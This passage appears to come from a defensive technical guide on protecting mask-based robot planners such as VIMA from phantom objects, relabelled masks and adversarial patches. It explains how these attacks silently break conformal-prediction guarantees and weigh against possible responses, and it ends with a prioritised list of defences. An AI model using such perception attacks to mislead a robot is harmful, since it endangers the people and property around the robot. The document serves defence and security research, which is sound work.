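| Block and phantom white box, with the bowl erased | – | 0.93 | Uses the phantom without asking |
| Block and bowl, with the bowl's mask stretched | 0.90 | – | Uses the bowl's wrong position without asking |

KnowNo helps in the second row because the phantom makes the instruction ambiguous. In the last row, the language model receives the same names as before, so its confidence should not drop. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that KnowNo's guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the objects correctly.

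*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on network security, gives the general form of the problem. If $F_{\text{clean}}$ and $F_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of clean and attacked inputs whose error score is at most a given value, an attack that raises the error scores leads to

$$F_{\text{adv}}(\hat q) < F_{\text{clean}}(\hat q) \approx 1-\epsilon.$$

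The left side can fall as far as zero, and the robot gets no warning when it does.

Two papers offer partial remedies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes methods that keep the guarantee for changes up to a fixed size but produce a more cautious set of options. A limit suited to faint noise would not cover a relabelled patch, which completely changes up to 9% of the map. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) set the threshold on attacked inputs and found that the guarantee could then hold across a range of attack strengths. A team could similarly add relabelled scenes when it sets the threshold, but the guarantee would apply only to that mixture of scenes.

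Applying this to VIMA would take further work because VIMA outputs positions instead of choosing from a list of options. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction directly to a vision-language model's scores for navigation actions. A similar method for VIMA could use the probabilities it gives to position bins. It would treat neighbouring bins as one answer and two distant groups of bins as a reason to ask for help.

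Asking a person for help takes up their time even when there is no attack. With a real robot arm that sorted toy food, Ren and colleagues aimed for 75% success and achieved 74%, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked for help in 92% of the trials. Ren's team had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clear instructions should ask less often. Labelling 400 scenes to set the threshold took 1.5 hours for tasks with one step and 4 hours for longer ones.

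When the robot asks a person about a suspected phantom, it should show them the camera image with the masks drawn on it. Someone who sees only "the bowl or the white box?" may assume that both exist. If the camera image could be false too, the person has to look at the table itself.

### Why the response has to be early

Removing a patch doesn't undo the movements it has already caused. Wu, Guo and colleagues measured this by removing an optimised patch at different moments and letting the original policy continue. On long tasks, the robot still succeeded in 77.9% of episodes when they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the actions, but in 36.2% when they removed it two seconds later. When they showed a random patch of the same size for two seconds, the robot succeeded in 95.7% of episodes, so blocking part of the view does not explain the loss.

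All the failed episodes ran out of time, and no object left the workspace, so some might have succeeded with a longer limit. A real robot can also break things, which would make a late response more harmful than it was in the simulator.

For VIMA, this is another reason to check just before each movement. A second check after the gripper closes can still detect that the robot has picked up the wrong object before it delivers it.

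### Four ways to respond

The comparison below follows from how each response works and does not rest on trials with phantom objects.

**Dropping the suspect object** is a good response to a phantom with an unused ID, because the other tokens are mostly intact. For a stretched mask, the program should drop only the suspect piece and keep the piece that matches the image. If the alarm is false and the dropped object is the target, the robot can't complete the task. Instruct2Act may even take the wrong object, because it picks whichever remaining crop best matches the instruction. A minimum match score would prevent this. A robot that plans around obstacles should remove the suspect from the list of things to pick up but keep avoiding it, in case it is real.

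**Looking again** works best from another viewpoint, and ideally with another segmenter, because the same segmenter will often repeat its mistake from the same viewpoint. It won't help against an attacker who controls the mask messages. A false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds.

**Touching** tests whether something solid is there. A robot with a suction cup can check whether the cup seals, and one with a two-fingered gripper can measure how far the fingers close. Neither test identifies the object, so a bowl relabelled as a block could pass. The robot should move slowly and limit its force, since it may hit the bare table. If the alarm was false, touching wastes several seconds and may knock over or damage a real object. The robot should never use touch to find out whether a suspected hand is real.

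**Stopping** is the right response when the object could be a person or when the other responses conflict. The team has to define "stop", because an arm that lets go of a heavy object when it stops is not safe. Usually the arm should hold its position and keep its grip. A false alarm halts the work until someone restarts it, and anyone who can trigger the alarm can halt the robot at will, perhaps with only a sheet of paper.

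With three checks per task and a 1% false-alarm rate, as before, 1,000 tasks produce about 30 false alarms. Handling them takes 2.5 minutes in total if the robot takes a second look lasting 5 seconds each time, half an hour if it asks a person who needs one minute to answer, and 2.5 hours if it stops and needs a five-minute restart. It therefore makes sense for the robot to look again first, ask if the doubt remains, and stop if nobody answers.

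### An order of adoption for a small team

The order below is for a team that runs a mask-based planner on a real arm and has little time for security work.

1. Define a safe stop and test it. Every other response needs it as a fallback.
2. Run the map and image checks before each movement, and authenticate the mask messages if they cross a network. Together these cover the relabelled patch, the more damaging of the two.
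3. Add a second look from another viewpoint, followed by a question that shows the masks on the image. This keeps most false alarms short.
4. Use the gripper's own measurements after each grasp, and compare the lifted object with its stored appearance. The robot can then put back a wrong object before it delivers it.
5. Retrain the planner on damaged maps if the team has the demonstrations and computing time. Retraining comes after the checks because it takes more work and cannot recover a position that is missing from both views.
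6. Set the threshold for asking by conformal prediction if unclear instructions are a common problem. It is a sound way to limit unnecessary questions, but it is not a defence against tampering.
7. Add patch removal only if tests show that optimised patches mislead the team's own segmenter, and measure success on clean scenes with the removal switched on. Certified defences can wait until they work with objects smaller than the patch.

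The map checks don't apply to a policy without masks, such as OpenVLA, so patch removal and training on attacked images move up the list to directly after the safe stop.
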